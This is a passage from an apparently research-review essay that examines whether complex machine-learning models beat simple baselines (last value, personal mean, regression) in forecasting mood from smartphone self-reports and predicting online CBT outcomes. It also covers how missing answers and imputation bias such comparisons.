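The evidence that nonlinearity itself helps is also limited. The closest linear counterpart is the Kalman filter, and the network beat it significantly only in sample 2. Fechtelpeter and colleagues conclude from their own comparison that the hidden state was particularly useful for accuracy, while nonlinearity mainly revealed more links between items. In some configurations the network had fewer free parameters than VAR(1), so its advantage over VAR(1) may partly come from having a size better suited to the amount of data. The paper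 also reports that the network handled missing data better than linear models when the team deleted answers.

### The argument that simple forecasts cannot simulate exercises

Fechtelpeter and colleagues recommend that studies routinely report the last value as a demanding benchmark. They defend more complex models by arguing that the last value cannot simulate exercises and that its disadvantage grows over longer forecasts.

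VAR(1) can also simulate exercises, but its errors on answers given directly after an exercise were 19% larger than those of the last-value baseline in sample 2 and 8% larger in sample 3. The network's errors on the same answers were 3.5% and 5.5% smaller than the baseline's.

The team also checked the predictions more directly. It ranked the eight exercises twice for each participant, once by the network's predicted effect and once by the change in the participant's answers just after each exercise. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.25 in sample 2 and 0.33 in sample 3. When the team shuffled the exercise times, the correlations were close to zero, so the agreement does not come merely from general ups and downs in the answers. But for about a third of participants, the correlation was below 0.1 or negative.

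This check would be more convincing if it included a baseline. VAR(1) and the regression also estimate an effect for each exercise, and an even simpler method would rank exercises by the average change that followed each one on earlier days. If those rankings agreed equally well with the later effects, a service could choose exercises without the network. Half of the exercises in the three trials were picked at random, so choices and outcomes could also be compared directly.

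### Comparisons that leave out the simplest forecasts

Other studies have compared complex models mainly with one another. In *GP-HD*, Hoogendoorn, van Breda and Ruwaard (2019) forecast the mood and sleep of 60 patients with depression up to three days ahead. Pulick and colleagues predicted drinking among people recovering from alcohol use disorder. In *A Comparative Study of Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Large Language Models*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) predicted students' symptoms of anxiety and depression from phone data.

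| Study | Personal average as a baseline | Last value as a baseline | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fechtelpeter and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Linear models, recurrent network, Transformer |
| Hoogendoorn and colleagues | No | No, but one evolved equation is identical to it | Evolved equations, published model, recurrent networks |
| Pulick and colleagues | No, but average answers were inputs to the classifiers | No, but the latest answers were inputs to the classifiers | Personal dynamic linear models, classifiers |
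| Feng and colleagues | No | No | Classifiers, neural networks, language models |

Hoogendoorn and colleagues used genetic programming, which starts with random equations and repeatedly alters and recombines the best ones. For sleep, the search produced an equation that sets tomorrow's sleep equal to today's. This is the last-value forecast, which they had not planned to test. In 30 patients whose data were not used in the search, its median root mean squared error one day ahead was 0.078 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.198 for a recurrent network trained separately on each patient and 0.302 for one trained on the other 30 patients.

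The equation for mood also resembles a simple baseline:

next mood = mood + γ × sleep × (γ − mood)

Each patient has their own γ. The forecast starts from the latest mood and moves part of the way towards γ, much as AR(1) moves towards the patient's average. The forecast moves further towards γ after a good night's sleep.

The sleep result probably favours the last-value baseline too much. The app did not ask every question every day, and the team filled each gap with a straight line between the answers on either side. If a patient rates sleep at 0.4 on Monday and 0.6 on Friday, the filled-in values rise by 0.05 a day, so a prediction that repeats the previous day's value is off by only 0.05. The statistical test also suited the data poorly. The paper reports a rank-sum test, which treats the errors of two methods as if they came from different patients. A signed-rank test would have used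 the pairing and had a better chance of detecting differences.

Pulick and colleagues' benchmark classifiers were harder to beat. They were a logistic regression and a set of boosted decision trees, both trained on other participants. Their inputs included the latest answers, the average of the last three, a longer-term average and whether the person had drunk alcohol in the past one, three or five days. But the study did not include a forecast based on the share of past days on which a person drank.

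That omission matters because nearly 45% of participants reported no drinking during the study, while others drank repeatedly. The team pooled many people's predictions to calculate the AUC, so a model could score well by identifying who drinks often, without predicting when they drink. A dynamic linear model trained on 75 days had all 75 days of a person's drinking history, whereas the classifiers' inputs covered drinking over only the last five days. The personal models' lead typically grew with more data, and some of it may come from this longer record. Adding each person's past drinking rate to the logistic regression would test that explanation.

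Pulick and colleagues compared the methods over 15 repeats of five-fold cross-validation and fitted a Bayesian model to the resulting AUCs. For predicting same-day drinking, the probability that the personal models were best was 0.73 with 15 days of data, 0.999 with 30, 0.76 with 45 and 0.999 with 60. These swings suggest that the result is less certain than 0.999 implies. Every repeat used the same 148 people, so repeating the cross-validation reduces the effect of how the data were split but adds no new participants. A bootstrap over participants would show how much the ranking depends on who took part. The probability also counts any lead, however small.

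Feng and colleagues used data from 215 students at one American college. The models used a week of phone data to predict which of four severity levels each student would be in at the end of the following week. The main measure was macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the four levels equally. Each level's F1 combines the share of predictions of that level that are right with the share of true cases the model identifies.

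The study had no planned baseline that always predicts the most common level, but two of the language models acted as one when given no examples. Both predicted "normal" every time, with an accuracy of 55.2% and a macro-F1 of 0.178. The next table compares that score with several trained models. The paper reports how much a label identifying the student raised each model's score, so subtracting that gain gives the score without the label.

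| Model | Accuracy with label | Without label | Macro-F1 with label | Without label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "normal" | – | 55.2% | – | 0.178 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 64.4% | 55.3% | 0.453 | 0.304 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 66.6% | 55.0% | 0.544 | 0.180 |
| Transformer | 64.2% | 44.7% | 0.581 | 0.287 |

Without the label, no classifier or neural network beat the accuracy of always answering "normal" by more than about half a percentage point. Two language models that the team had fine-tuned on the students' data did slightly better, at 58% to 59%. The Transformer's training gave extra weight to hard-to-classify cases, which can lower accuracy, but its macro-F1 also fell by half. The classifiers and neural networks apparently learned mostly each student's usual level. The student's most common earlier level would therefore be the obvious baseline and the latest level another,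 and either could match the Transformer.

The forecasting task was also easier than it sounds. The symptom questionnaire covers the previous two weeks, so the students were rating a period that included the week of phone data.

The language models were GPT-4.1 and three sizes of Qwen3, all much weaker than current models. With a few labelled examples, their macro-F1 scores were between 0.441 and 0.442. Models of such different sizes may have scored so similarly because they mostly repeated the levels in the examples. If those examples were the student's own recent records, the models were in effect making a last-value forecast.

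That baseline is worth including because it can outperform a trained model. In *EduGage* (2026), a study outside mental health, people rated their engagement while watching educational videos. Repeating the last rating predicted later ratings better than a model trained on sensor data did at every future interval tested.

*PULSE* (2026), a more recent study, tested language-model agents that searched the phone records of 50 cancer survivors before each prediction. The agents outperformed a regression trained on about 16,000 entries from 349 other participants, with balanced accuracy higher by 0.027 for positive feelings, 0.037 for negative feelings and 0.119 for availability for an intervention. The agents could also look up a participant's earlier outcomes, while the regression, trained on other people, had no information about that participant's usual level. Some of the margin may therefore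 come from personal history, which a simple personal average would also capture.

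## Using regression as the baseline for predicting who will benefit from online therapy

Personal averages cannot predict the result of a 12-week ICBT course, so the natural baseline there is a regression fitted to former patients. Suppose one for depression gives this formula for the MADRS-S, with invented coefficients:

final score = 1 + 0.1 × (pre-treatment score) + 0.6 × (week-four score)

A patient who started at 26 and is now at 20 gets a forecast of 1 + 2.6 + 12 = 15.6. This is above both the remission cut-off and half the starting score, so the regression predicts failure while there are still eight weeks to adapt the treatment. A patient who started at 26 and is now at 15 gets a forecast of 12.6, which counts as a success because it is less than half of 26. Using the week-four score itself as the forecast would have predicted failure for both patients, because it does not account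 for how much former patients improved after week four.

### Ten algorithms and four sets of variables

Hentati Isacsson and colleagues compared linear regression with nine other algorithms on the records of 6,695 patients, using four sets of input variables. One set had only weekly symptoms, age and gender, and experts picked a second, larger set. The other two came from principal component analysis (PCA), which condenses many variables into fewer combinations that keep most of the variation in the data. Linear PCA uses weighted sums of the variables, and kernel PCA also allows nonlinear combinations.

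| Variables | Average balanced accuracy at week four |
|---|---|
| Weekly symptoms, age and gender | 71.9% |
| Handpicked | 71.8% |
| Linear PCA | 67.1% |
| Kernel PCA | 61.1% |

These averages cover all the algorithms, several groups of patients and two ways of handling missing data. PCA combines variables without using the outcome, so it can dilute the symptom scores that predict the outcome best. The team did not run PCA on the pooled patients, whose outcomes were easier to predict, but that explains only about one point of the gap.

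With all patients pooled and missing values filled in, the nine algorithms averaged 78.1% using the handpicked variables. Linear regression reached 77.8% using only the smallest set of variables. Both figures are well above 67%, the threshold for clinical usefulness that the team took from an earlier trial.

### Separating the gain from data from the gain from the algorithm

The models that scored 78.1% and 77.8% differ in both their variables and their algorithms. If the more complex model had performed clearly better, it would have been impossible to tell which difference was responsible. A two-by-two comparison separates the two effects by testing both algorithms on both sets of variables. The data gain is the improvement from adding variables with the same algorithm, and the algorithm gain is the improvement from changing the algorithm with the same variables.

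Hentati Isacsson and colleagues report all four results for week four:

| Variables | Linear regression | Average of the nine other algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly symptoms, age and gender | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| Handpicked | 79.0% | 78.1% |

The extra variables raised regression's accuracy by 1.2 points and that of the other algorithms by 0.2 on average. Replacing regression with the other algorithms raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the smallest set of variables and lowered it by 0.9 on the handpicked set. All of these differences are smaller than the variation in accuracy between the parts of the data used for testing, which was about 2 points.

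The right-hand column is also a poor measure of what complex algorithms can do. Five of the nine algorithms it averages (lasso, ridge, elastic net, Bayesian ridge and a linear support vector machine) predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, as linear regression does, so the comparison is mostly between linear regression and other linear models.

The best result came from a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can find nonlinear patterns. With the handpicked variables it reached 80.7%, compared with 79.0% for regression. If successes and failures were equally common, a lead of 1.7 points would mean 17 more correct predictions per 1,000 patients. This lead is probably an overestimate, because the random forest was the best of nine methods and the team did not use nested cross-validation to tune them. A random forest had also filled in the missing outcomes, and without the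 filled-in outcomes the lead was only half a point.

There is some further evidence for a small advantage. Across the separate models for depression, panic disorder and social anxiety, the paper reports that the random forest beat regression by 1.8 points (95% interval 0.5 to 3.1), although the two averages it gives, 76.0% and 74.7%, differ by only 1.3. The 1.8-point estimate leaves out the PCA variables, on which the random forest did worse.

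Waiting for more symptom scores improved predictions much more than changing the algorithm did. The random forest's balanced accuracy was 71.8% at screening, 72.6% just before treatment and 80.7% at week four.

### Models that follow symptoms over time

Weekly scores form a time series, so a model designed for time series might use them better than an ordinary regression. Hentati Isacsson, Zantvoort and colleagues (2024), in *Making the most out of timeseries symptom data*, tested this on 6,436 patients from the same clinic. They compared linear regression and a random forest with three models that account for time:

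- a multilevel regression, which estimates how each patient's symptoms differ from the average course
- a mixed-effects random forest, which adds similar patient-specific estimates to a random forest
- a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is a type of recurrent network

Every model used only symptom scores and the type of treatment. The team first predicted the final outcome from two scores recorded before treatment, then added the first three scores recorded during treatment.

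| Scores available | Lowest balanced accuracy | Highest balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two from before treatment | 65.6% (multilevel regression) | 67.5% (LSTM) |
| Two from before and three from during treatment | 73.2% (multilevel regression) | 73.8% (random forest) |

The best and worst models differed by just under 2 points with two scores and by 0.6 points with five. Adding the other three scores raised the average by 6.6 points, more than three times the largest difference between models.

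The time-series models did not help partly because the ordinary regression already had information about time. It has a separate coefficient for each week's score, so it can give the latest score more weight than the first. With only two or five scores per patient, there is little else to learn from the sequence. The authors tried only a few settings for the LSTM, and they suggest that more frequent measurements might favour it.

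All five models were still imprecise. With five scores, the typical error (RMSE) for the final score was 12% of the scale, or about 6.5 points on the MADRS-S. Many patients' final scores fall within that distance of the cutoff between success and failure, so any of these models will misclassify a good number of them.

The two studies agree, but they are not independent evidence. Both used patients treated at the Stockholm clinic from 2008 onwards, so most of their patients were probably the same.

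### Predicting before treatment starts

A prediction at intake could change which treatment a patient starts, but it cannot use scores recorded during treatment. Kravchenko and colleagues made such predictions for 1,790 patients of the same clinic and held out the most recent 20%, or 356 people. They predicted clinically meaningful improvement, defined as remission or a large enough fall in symptoms.

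The baseline was a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It used 28 answers that patients gave at screening. The fuller models used 56 variables, including national register data on earlier diagnoses, medication and income. On the held-out patients, the baseline had an AUC of 0.695, and the fuller models had AUCs from 0.732 to 0.749.

| Variables | Logistic regression, held-out patients | Random forest, held-out patients | Logistic regression, cross-validation | Random forest, cross-validation |
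|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 screening answers | 0.695 | Not reported | 0.676 | Not reported |
| 56 variables | 0.732 | 0.749 | 0.701 | 0.690 |

On the held-out patients, adding variables to the logistic regression improved performance by 0.037, and switching to a random forest improved it by another 0.017, for a total of 0.054. In cross-validation on the earlier patients, however, the random forest performed 0.011 worse than the regression. The evidence that adding variables helps is therefore more consistent than the evidence that switching to a random forest does.

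Neither gain is certain. The random forest was significantly better than the baseline (p = 0.04), but the two models differ in both variables and algorithm, and the team did not correct for its 21 comparisons. The fuller logistic regression was not significantly better than the baseline, and part of its gain may come from tuning and variable selection, which the baseline did not have. The authors acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the value of the register data from these differences in method.

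The missing result matters most to a clinic that has no access to national registers. If a random forest using only the 28 screening answers had an AUC of 0.74, the clinic could get most of the improvement by changing the algorithm. If the AUC were 0.70, the clinic would have little reason to change it. Testing this model and a tuned logistic regression on the same answers would require no new data.

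Improvement was much more common in panic disorder (81%) than in depression (58%) or social anxiety (52%). A model even simpler than the regression, using only the diagnosis, had an AUC of 0.625. More than half of the regression baseline's advantage over guessing may therefore come from the diagnosis.

The definition of success also affects how hard it is to predict. When the team retrained one of its fuller models, the AUC was 0.828 for remission but only 0.685 for a large enough percentage fall in symptoms. Remission may be easier to predict because some patients start close to the cut-off, which was also a concern in the schizophrenia trials. Comparing the model with a regression on diagnosis and pre-treatment score would show how much the other variables add.

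### Estimating the best possible accuracy

A two-by-two comparison covers only algorithms that someone has tried. In *The Ceiling Is in the Channel*, Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues (2026) try to estimate the highest balanced accuracy that any algorithm could reach with a given set of variables. If a patient's probability of the outcome is p, the best yes-or-no prediction is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. Averaging this over patients, with both outcomes weighted equally, gives the ceiling.

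Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the team estimated them with machine-learning models. In data on 99,343 hospital stays and 253,680 survey respondents, the best model came within 0.03 percentage points of the estimated ceiling.

Accuracy that matches the estimated ceiling is weaker evidence than it seems that a model has no room for improvement. When a model's probabilities are well calibrated, its accuracy matches what those probabilities imply, even if the model has missed a useful pattern. For example, a model that gives every patient a probability of 0.5 has an estimated ceiling of 50% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, so it appears impossible to improve.

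The paper's comparison of different kinds of data is more useful. For predicting high blood sugar in 10,219 adults, the estimated ceiling was 71.1% with questionnaire answers, 71.5% with physical measurements and 76.2% with both. Neither kind was clearly better alone, but each contained information that the other lacked. Similarly, a new kind of data can help predict the outcome of therapy if it adds information that the symptom scores lack.

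### Genetic scores and written messages

Genetic data did not improve Kravchenko and colleagues' predictions. They started with 615 polygenic scores, each of which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants on a trait, and kept 293 that seemed relevant. A model using only these scores had an AUC of 0.512 on the held-out patients, about the same as guessing. Adding its predictions to those of the best model without genetic data left the AUC at 0.747.

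Only the polygenic score for panic disorder was clearly associated with improvement. It was probably a weak substitute for the diagnosis, which the main model already included. The authors caution that 1,790 patients are probably too few for a genetic model of this kind, so a larger study could still find a small effect.

One might expect messages between patients and therapists to be more informative, since they include homework answers and descriptions of how treatment is going. In *Natural language processing models for predicting treatment outcomes*, Hentati Isacsson, Gómez-Zaragozá and colleagues (2025) analysed 68,094 messages from the first 28 days of treatment for 6,613 patients. Their most successful text model was a version of the language model BERT that they adapted to predict final symptom scores.

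| Forecast | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average final score for every patient | 55% |
| BERT on messages | 60% |
| BERT on messages and symptom scores | 68% |
| Linear regression on symptom scores | 70% |

In the first row, every patient gets the same forecast, which is the average final score of 27% of the maximum. On the 28-point panic scale this is 7.6 points, just below the cut-off of 8, so the forecast predicts success for every panic patient. These patients improve more often than others, which is why the first row is above 50%. Using the messages raised balanced accuracy by about 5 percentage points over this forecast, so they contained a little information about the outcome.

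There is no sign that adding BERT to the symptom scores improved predictions, but the results are too uncertain to show that it made them worse. The 95% interval was 60% to 81% for the regression and 62% to 73% for BERT with symptom scores.

The study was also a limited test of whether the text of the messages improves prediction. BERT could process only 510 words or parts of words per patient, at most about a sixth of an average exchange of 3,194 words. A version that processed more text did worse, but the team had little computing power to tune it because the messages could not leave the clinic's systems. BERT is also much less capable than current language models.

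A third approach, based on word counts, failed for a different reason. Its test results were identical to those of the average forecast, even with the symptom scores included. The penalty on its coefficients had apparently reduced them all to zero, so this result does not show whether the words have predictive value.

A fairer test would add the text model's forecast to the symptom regression as another input. Because the regression would use the symptom scores in the same way, any improvement on held-out patients would come from the messages.

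### Machine learning against logistic regression

Researchers have argued for years about whether machine learning predicts medical outcomes better than regression. In *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (2019), Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues reviewed 71 studies published in 2016 and 2017 and extracted 282 comparisons of machine learning with logistic regression. They rated a comparison at high risk of bias if the validation was flawed or unclear, or if the two methods differed in their predictors or in certain steps of data preparation. A comparison of a logistic regression on 28 variables with a random forest on 56 would be at high risk of bias because the predictors differ.

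The review measured differences in logit(AUC), which is ln(AUC / (1 − AUC)). In the 137 comparisons at high risk of bias, machine learning scored 0.34 higher than regression on average, enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to 0.81. In the 145 at low risk, the average difference was 0.00, so most of machine learning's apparent advantage came from comparisons that could not measure it fairly.

The average of zero does not rule out modest gains. The 95% interval is −0.18 to 0.18, and a gain of 0.18 on this scale would raise an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. In the study by Kravchenko and colleagues, the random forest's lead over the fuller logistic regression was only 0.09 on the same scale. The review also counted single decision trees as machine learning, and these did worse than the other methods, so the average understates how well the stronger methods did.

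The main objection is that machine learning needs large or complicated data to outperform regression. Half of the reviewed studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, and half considered no more than 19 predictors. Only seven had more than 100 predictors, and all 23 of their comparisons were at high risk of bias. The median difference in AUC in those comparisons was −0.005, which does not support the objection but is too unreliable to refute it.

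Sample size may matter more than the number of predictors. *Sample Size Requirements for Popular Classification Algorithms in Tabular Clinical Data* (Silvey and Liu, 2024) measured how AUC changed with sample size in 16 clinical data sets. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites that work as showing that a random forest may need over 20 times as many events per predictor as logistic regression. Adding hundreds of variables without adding patients could therefore favour regression.

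Hu and colleagues accept that machine learning is clearly better for images and text, but find its advantage inconsistent for data in tables. They criticize the 2019 review for comparing only AUCs and for not investigating why the differences varied between studies. They conclude that better data will improve clinical predictions more than complex models will.

Hu and colleagues base their argument on other people's studies and report no new experiment. The Stockholm results support part of it, since extra weeks of symptom scores improved predictions far more than any change of algorithm. But those results concern how relevant the data are to the outcome. They don't show how much a clinic would gain from more accurate or complete records, which is what Hu and colleagues mean by quality.

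Papers also differ on which methods count as regression and which count as machine learning. Christodoulou and colleagues count lasso and ridge regression as regression, while Hentati Isacsson and colleagues include them among their machine-learning algorithms. A clinic can avoid this problem by naming the exact methods it compares.

The newest alternatives to regression are tabular foundation models, neural networks trained in advance on millions of simulated tables. They use a clinic's past cases to predict new ones without further fitting. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared three of these models with a penalized logistic regression on simulated patients whose true risks were known. It mainly tested calibration, which is how close the predicted risks were to the true ones.

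TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 were each equivalent to regression in 44 of the 48 main scenarios and never worse. The third model, TabICLv2, was equivalent in 40, better in four and worse in four. All the clear improvements came in scenarios with only 200 patients and an outcome that affected 3% of them, which is very different from ICBT, where failure is common.

The margins for equivalence were wide enough to allow real differences between methods counted as equivalent. In 12 of the 48 scenarios, even a perfect model that predicted every true risk counted only as equivalent to regression. In a separate set of 1,000 randomly chosen scenarios, the foundation models were better calibrated than regression by more than the margin in 25% to 38% of scenarios and worse by that much in none. The study did not establish which method ranks patients better, and Ebrahim cites early clinical studies in which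 TabPFN ranked them at least as well as logistic regression. A clinic with data from several thousand completed courses of therapy could reasonably test one of these models against a regression that uses the same variables.

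## Handling missing answers when models and baselines are compared

A clinic can score its forecasts only for patients who filled in the last questionnaire, and a phone app that asks questions several times a day can score its forecasts only for the questions that patients answered. Nobody knows how well any method forecast the missing answers. Missing answers may also leave the model with too little data to learn from, and may leave a baseline such as the personal mean with too little data to be accurate, which makes it too easy to beat.

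### How many answers go missing

Compliance is the share of prompts that people answer. *Readdressing the Ongoing Challenge of Missing Data in Youth Ecological Momentary Assessment* (Drexl, Ralisa and colleagues, 2025) found average compliance of 72% across 216 samples of children and adolescents. Compliance was 0.8 percentage points lower with each later year of publication. The true average is probably lower, because some studies count only participants who answered enough prompts to stay in the analysis.

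Henry, Pandya and colleagues (2026), in *Adherence to ecological momentary assessment studies in children and adolescents with psychopathology*, put compliance at 74% for young people with mental-health problems and 80% for healthy ones. Compliance can be even lower among adults. In *Patterns of compliance with ecological momentary assessment for physical behavior in adults*, 626 people in four European countries answered 63% of surveys, and they answered less often at weekends than on weekdays.

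Missing answers reduce a model's usable data by more than the percentage of prompts missed. A model that forecasts from the previous answer needs two answers in a row for each training example. If people answer 72% of prompts and each skip is independent of the others, only 52% of neighbouring pairs are complete. In the bipolar study by Busk and colleagues, patients answered on 83% of days, but requiring four days of history for each forecast left only 5,881 usable examples from 15,975 self-assessments.

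### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians distinguish three mechanisms by what the chance of a missing answer depends on (*Imputing Missing Data in Longitudinal Life-Logging Athlete Data*, 2026). Answers are missing completely at random if that chance is unrelated to any data, as when a phone fails. They are missing at random if it depends only on recorded data, such as the time of day or the patient's earlier answers. They are missing not at random if it still depends on the missing answer after accounting for all recorded data.

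If a patient stops answering when they feel worst, their answers are missing not at random. Suppose this patient's mood is 6 on 20 days of a month and 2 on the other 10, and they answer on all the good days but only two of the bad ones. Their answers average 5.6, but their real average mood is 4.7.

We can compare a constant forecast of 6 with the forecasts of a model that correctly predicts 2 on every bad day but also wrongly predicts 2 on three good days.

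| Forecast | Mean absolute error, 22 answered days | Mean absolute error, all 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Always 6 | 0.36 | 1.33 |
| Model | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The constant forecast looks better than the model on the days the patient answered. Over the whole month, though, its error is more than three times the model's, and it misses every day on which the patient needed help. Missing answers can also favour a complicated model. For example, if a model forecasts recovery for a patient who stopped answering because they did not recover, the missing answers hide its error.

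Whether answers are missing at random depends partly on what the app records. Stone, Schneider and Smyth (2023), in *Evaluation of Pressing Issues in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, give the example of someone who ignores a prompt during a marital dispute, and class such cases as probably missing at random. That holds only if the data contain some information about the dispute. Otherwise, the dispute is a common cause of the low mood and the missing answer, and no analysis can adjust for it.

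### Do patients answer less when they feel worse?

Some people miss prompts because of how they feel. In interviews for *Acceptability and Feasibility of a Smartphone-Based Real-Time Assessment of Suicide*, one participant described swiping notifications away by reflex when in a bad mood. Another skipped the last day because it was the anniversary of a loved one's death and "my responses would have changed drastically".

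Larger studies differ on how common this is. *Investigating Receptivity and Affect Using Machine Learning* describes a study of 261 people by Murray and colleagues, in which stress and negative feelings at one prompt made people less likely to answer the next. But *Uncovering the Missing Pieces* cites a study of 450 students in which enthusiasm was the only emotion or circumstance examined that predicted whether they would answer the next prompt. In *Momentary Mood and Affiliation Following Social Interactions in the Digital Age*, compliance was unrelated to participants' symptoms of anxiety or depression. That result compares people with one another, so participants may still have skipped prompts at their own worst moments.

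*Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* followed psychotherapy outpatients who answered 85% of prompts. Earlier suicidal thoughts did not predict a missing answer, and the paper concludes that answers were probably missing at random. The test can't establish this, because it uses only recorded answers. It would miss a patient whose thoughts worsened after the last answer and who then ignored the next prompt.

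Testing for that requires a measure of symptoms that doesn't depend on patients answering phone surveys. In *Ecological Assessment of Transdiagnostic Clinical Symptoms in Serious Mental Illness* (Chung, Gillis and colleagues, 2025), trained raters interviewed 56 outpatients about once a month. Patients with more severe symptoms at the interview had not answered fewer surveys in the two weeks before it. This is the most reassuring result among these studies, although patients could still have skipped surveys on a few bad days without much changing the two-week total.

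There is too little evidence to rule out a link between missing answers and the rarest, most serious outcomes. *Smartphone-Measured Sleep Health Risk Factors Detect Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among Adolescents* reports no significant association between missing weekly surveys and suicidal events. But only 11 of the 145 participants had such an event, and the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.19 to 2.79.

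Most missed prompts may have ordinary causes. Of 58 participants in *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, about two-thirds said they had missed prompts because they were busy, and 15% because the burden was too high. By contrast, *Stochastic Volatility under Informative Missingness* (2025) argues that self-reports prompted by phone are inherently missing not at random. The studies above don't support that claim for every group of patients, but few teams have checked. Drexl and colleagues found some analysis of missing data in only 52 of 258 studies, and only nine samples had results on symptom severity, too few to combine.

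### How many answers a personal mean needs

The personal mean is a weaker baseline when a patient has few answers, even if the others are missing completely at random. Let W be the within-patient variance and B the between-patient variance. We assume for now that a patient's answers are independent of one another.

The population mean ignores differences between patients, so its expected squared error on a new answer is W + B. The personal mean avoids B, but an average of n answers has an error variance of its own, W/n. Its expected squared error is therefore

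W + W/n = W(1 + 1/n)

The personal mean is better only when W/n is smaller than B, so n must exceed W/B. With W = 1 and B = 0.25, a patient needs more than four answers.

Partial pooling avoids having to choose between the two means. It starts from the population mean and moves part of the way towards the personal mean:

forecast = population mean + k × (personal mean − population mean), where k = n / (n + W/B)

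If the population mean is 5, W/B is 4, and a patient's four answers average 3, then k is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 and the forecast is 4. The expected squared error is W(1 + 1/(n + W/B)), the same as for the personal mean with W/B more answers. In this example, pooling therefore lowers the expected error as much as collecting four more answers from every patient would.

| Answers from the patient | Population mean | Personal mean | Partial pooling |
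|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.08 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

Partial pooling has the lowest error in every row, and its advantage is largest for patients with few answers. For patients with two answers, a complicated model with a squared error of 1.20 would have 20% less error than the personal mean but still more than partial pooling. A model that learns from all patients needs to be compared with partial pooling, because its advantage over the personal mean mostly reflects the sharing of data between patients. The hierarchical regression that Busk and colleagues used applies partial pooling to every coefficient.

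Researchers can estimate W from the training patients as the average variance within patients. To estimate B, they can subtract W/n from the variance of those patients' observed averages, because that variance also includes the error in the averages.

Real answers are correlated, so the personal mean needs more of them to beat the population mean. If successive answers have a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 11 to give better forecasts far enough ahead that the latest answer no longer matters. A patient who answers 40% of daily questionnaires takes about four weeks to provide 11 answers.

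### Which days and patients reach the test set

Researchers often exclude sparse data to keep their error estimates stable. Fechtelpeter and colleagues tested only days with at least three answers, including the first, and left out participants who had no such day. The benchmark includes 145 of the roughly 180 participants in the three trials.

This rule selects for people who answer often. With six prompts a day and independent skips, someone who answers 72% of prompts would have about 70% of their days in the test, compared with about 27% for someone who answers 40%. If a participant answers in the morning, feels worse by noon and ignores the phone until the next day, that day is excluded.

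The rule also gives every forecast a recent starting point, because the first answer of the day is always available. In practice, an app would sometimes have to forecast from yesterday's answer or an older one. That would make the last-value forecast less accurate, and probably the dynamic models too, but would hardly change the personal mean. The benchmark's errors therefore apply to days when people use the app regularly, and the ranking of methods on other days is unknown.

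### Why random masking does not imitate real dropout

Fechtelpeter and colleagues also tested the models with fewer answers. They trained them on 30 to 80 past prompts and randomly deleted answers to simulate compliance from 80% down to 20%, averaging the results over five repetitions of each deletion. The linear models lost accuracy faster than the recurrent network. For the network, few gaps mattered more than a long record, so the team recommended consistent answering rather than longer studies.

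If a vector autoregression learns only from complete pairs of neighbouring answers, a shortage of pairs explains part of the linear models' loss. A record of 80 prompts has 79 pairs, of which about 51 are complete at 80% compliance but only about three at 20%. Three pairs are too few to estimate the model's 24 parameters per item. A personal mean could still be calculated from 16 answers, so such experiments should always include it, along with partial pooling.

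The experiment is good evidence about scattered, accidental gaps but much weaker evidence about patients who stop answering, for three reasons. First, random deletion removes good and bad moments in equal proportion, so the remaining answers still represent the patient's usual range. Second, it scatters the gaps, whereas real ones can be long. *Modeling Rare Events and Nonmonotone Nonignorable Missingness of Time-Varying Outcomes and Predictors* describes diaries with long blocks of missing days, partly because participants left the study or changed treatment. Third, only participants with plenty of answers to delete qualified, 17 in one sample and 19 in the other, and people who answer nearly everything may differ from those who don't.

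*PULSE* acknowledges the same limit. Its language-model agents' average balanced accuracy fell from 0.725 to 0.637 when they had to predict cancer survivors' states without the diary entry from that moment. The survivors had written those entries and the researchers hid them, so this comparison does not measure performance at the moments people skipped.

A more realistic experiment would copy the pattern of gaps from patients who rarely answer onto the records of patients who nearly always do. Researchers could also hide low moods more often than high ones. They would know the hidden answers, so they could score every method on those too, which is impossible with real gaps. *Beyond Anxiety and Avoidance* (2026), a study plan on romantic attachment, includes a simulated stress test of this kind, in which the chance of a response depends on the person's unrecorded current state.

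### Missing outcomes in online therapy

In ICBT, a missing final score is the most damaging gap. Hentati Isacsson and colleagues had no outcome for 1,017 of their 6,695 patients (15%), and many others were missing some input values. They compared case removal, which drops every patient with a missing value, with imputation by a random forest that used all the other variables.

Case removal, which drops patients with missing answers, lost 55% of the data on average, and between 28% and 86% depending on the variables and patient group. At week four, average balanced accuracy across all the models was 65.8% with case removal and 71.3% with imputation. Case removal leaves the models less data to learn from and changes who is in the test, so the two figures aren't measured on the same patients. A clinic can't use case removal, because therapists also need predictions for patients who skip a questionnaire.

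Filling in missing inputs is therefore reasonable, but filling in missing outcomes and then scoring the models on them is more doubtful. The nine machine-learning algorithms averaged 78.1% when the team filled in both inputs and outcomes, and 74.6% when it filled in only the inputs.

An imputed outcome is a prediction based on much the same information that the model uses. If the imputation gives a patient a final score of 13 and the model predicts 14, the model's error is counted as one point, even though the patient's real score might have been 25. Imputed scores are also easier to predict than real ones because they lack the unpredictable variation in real scores.

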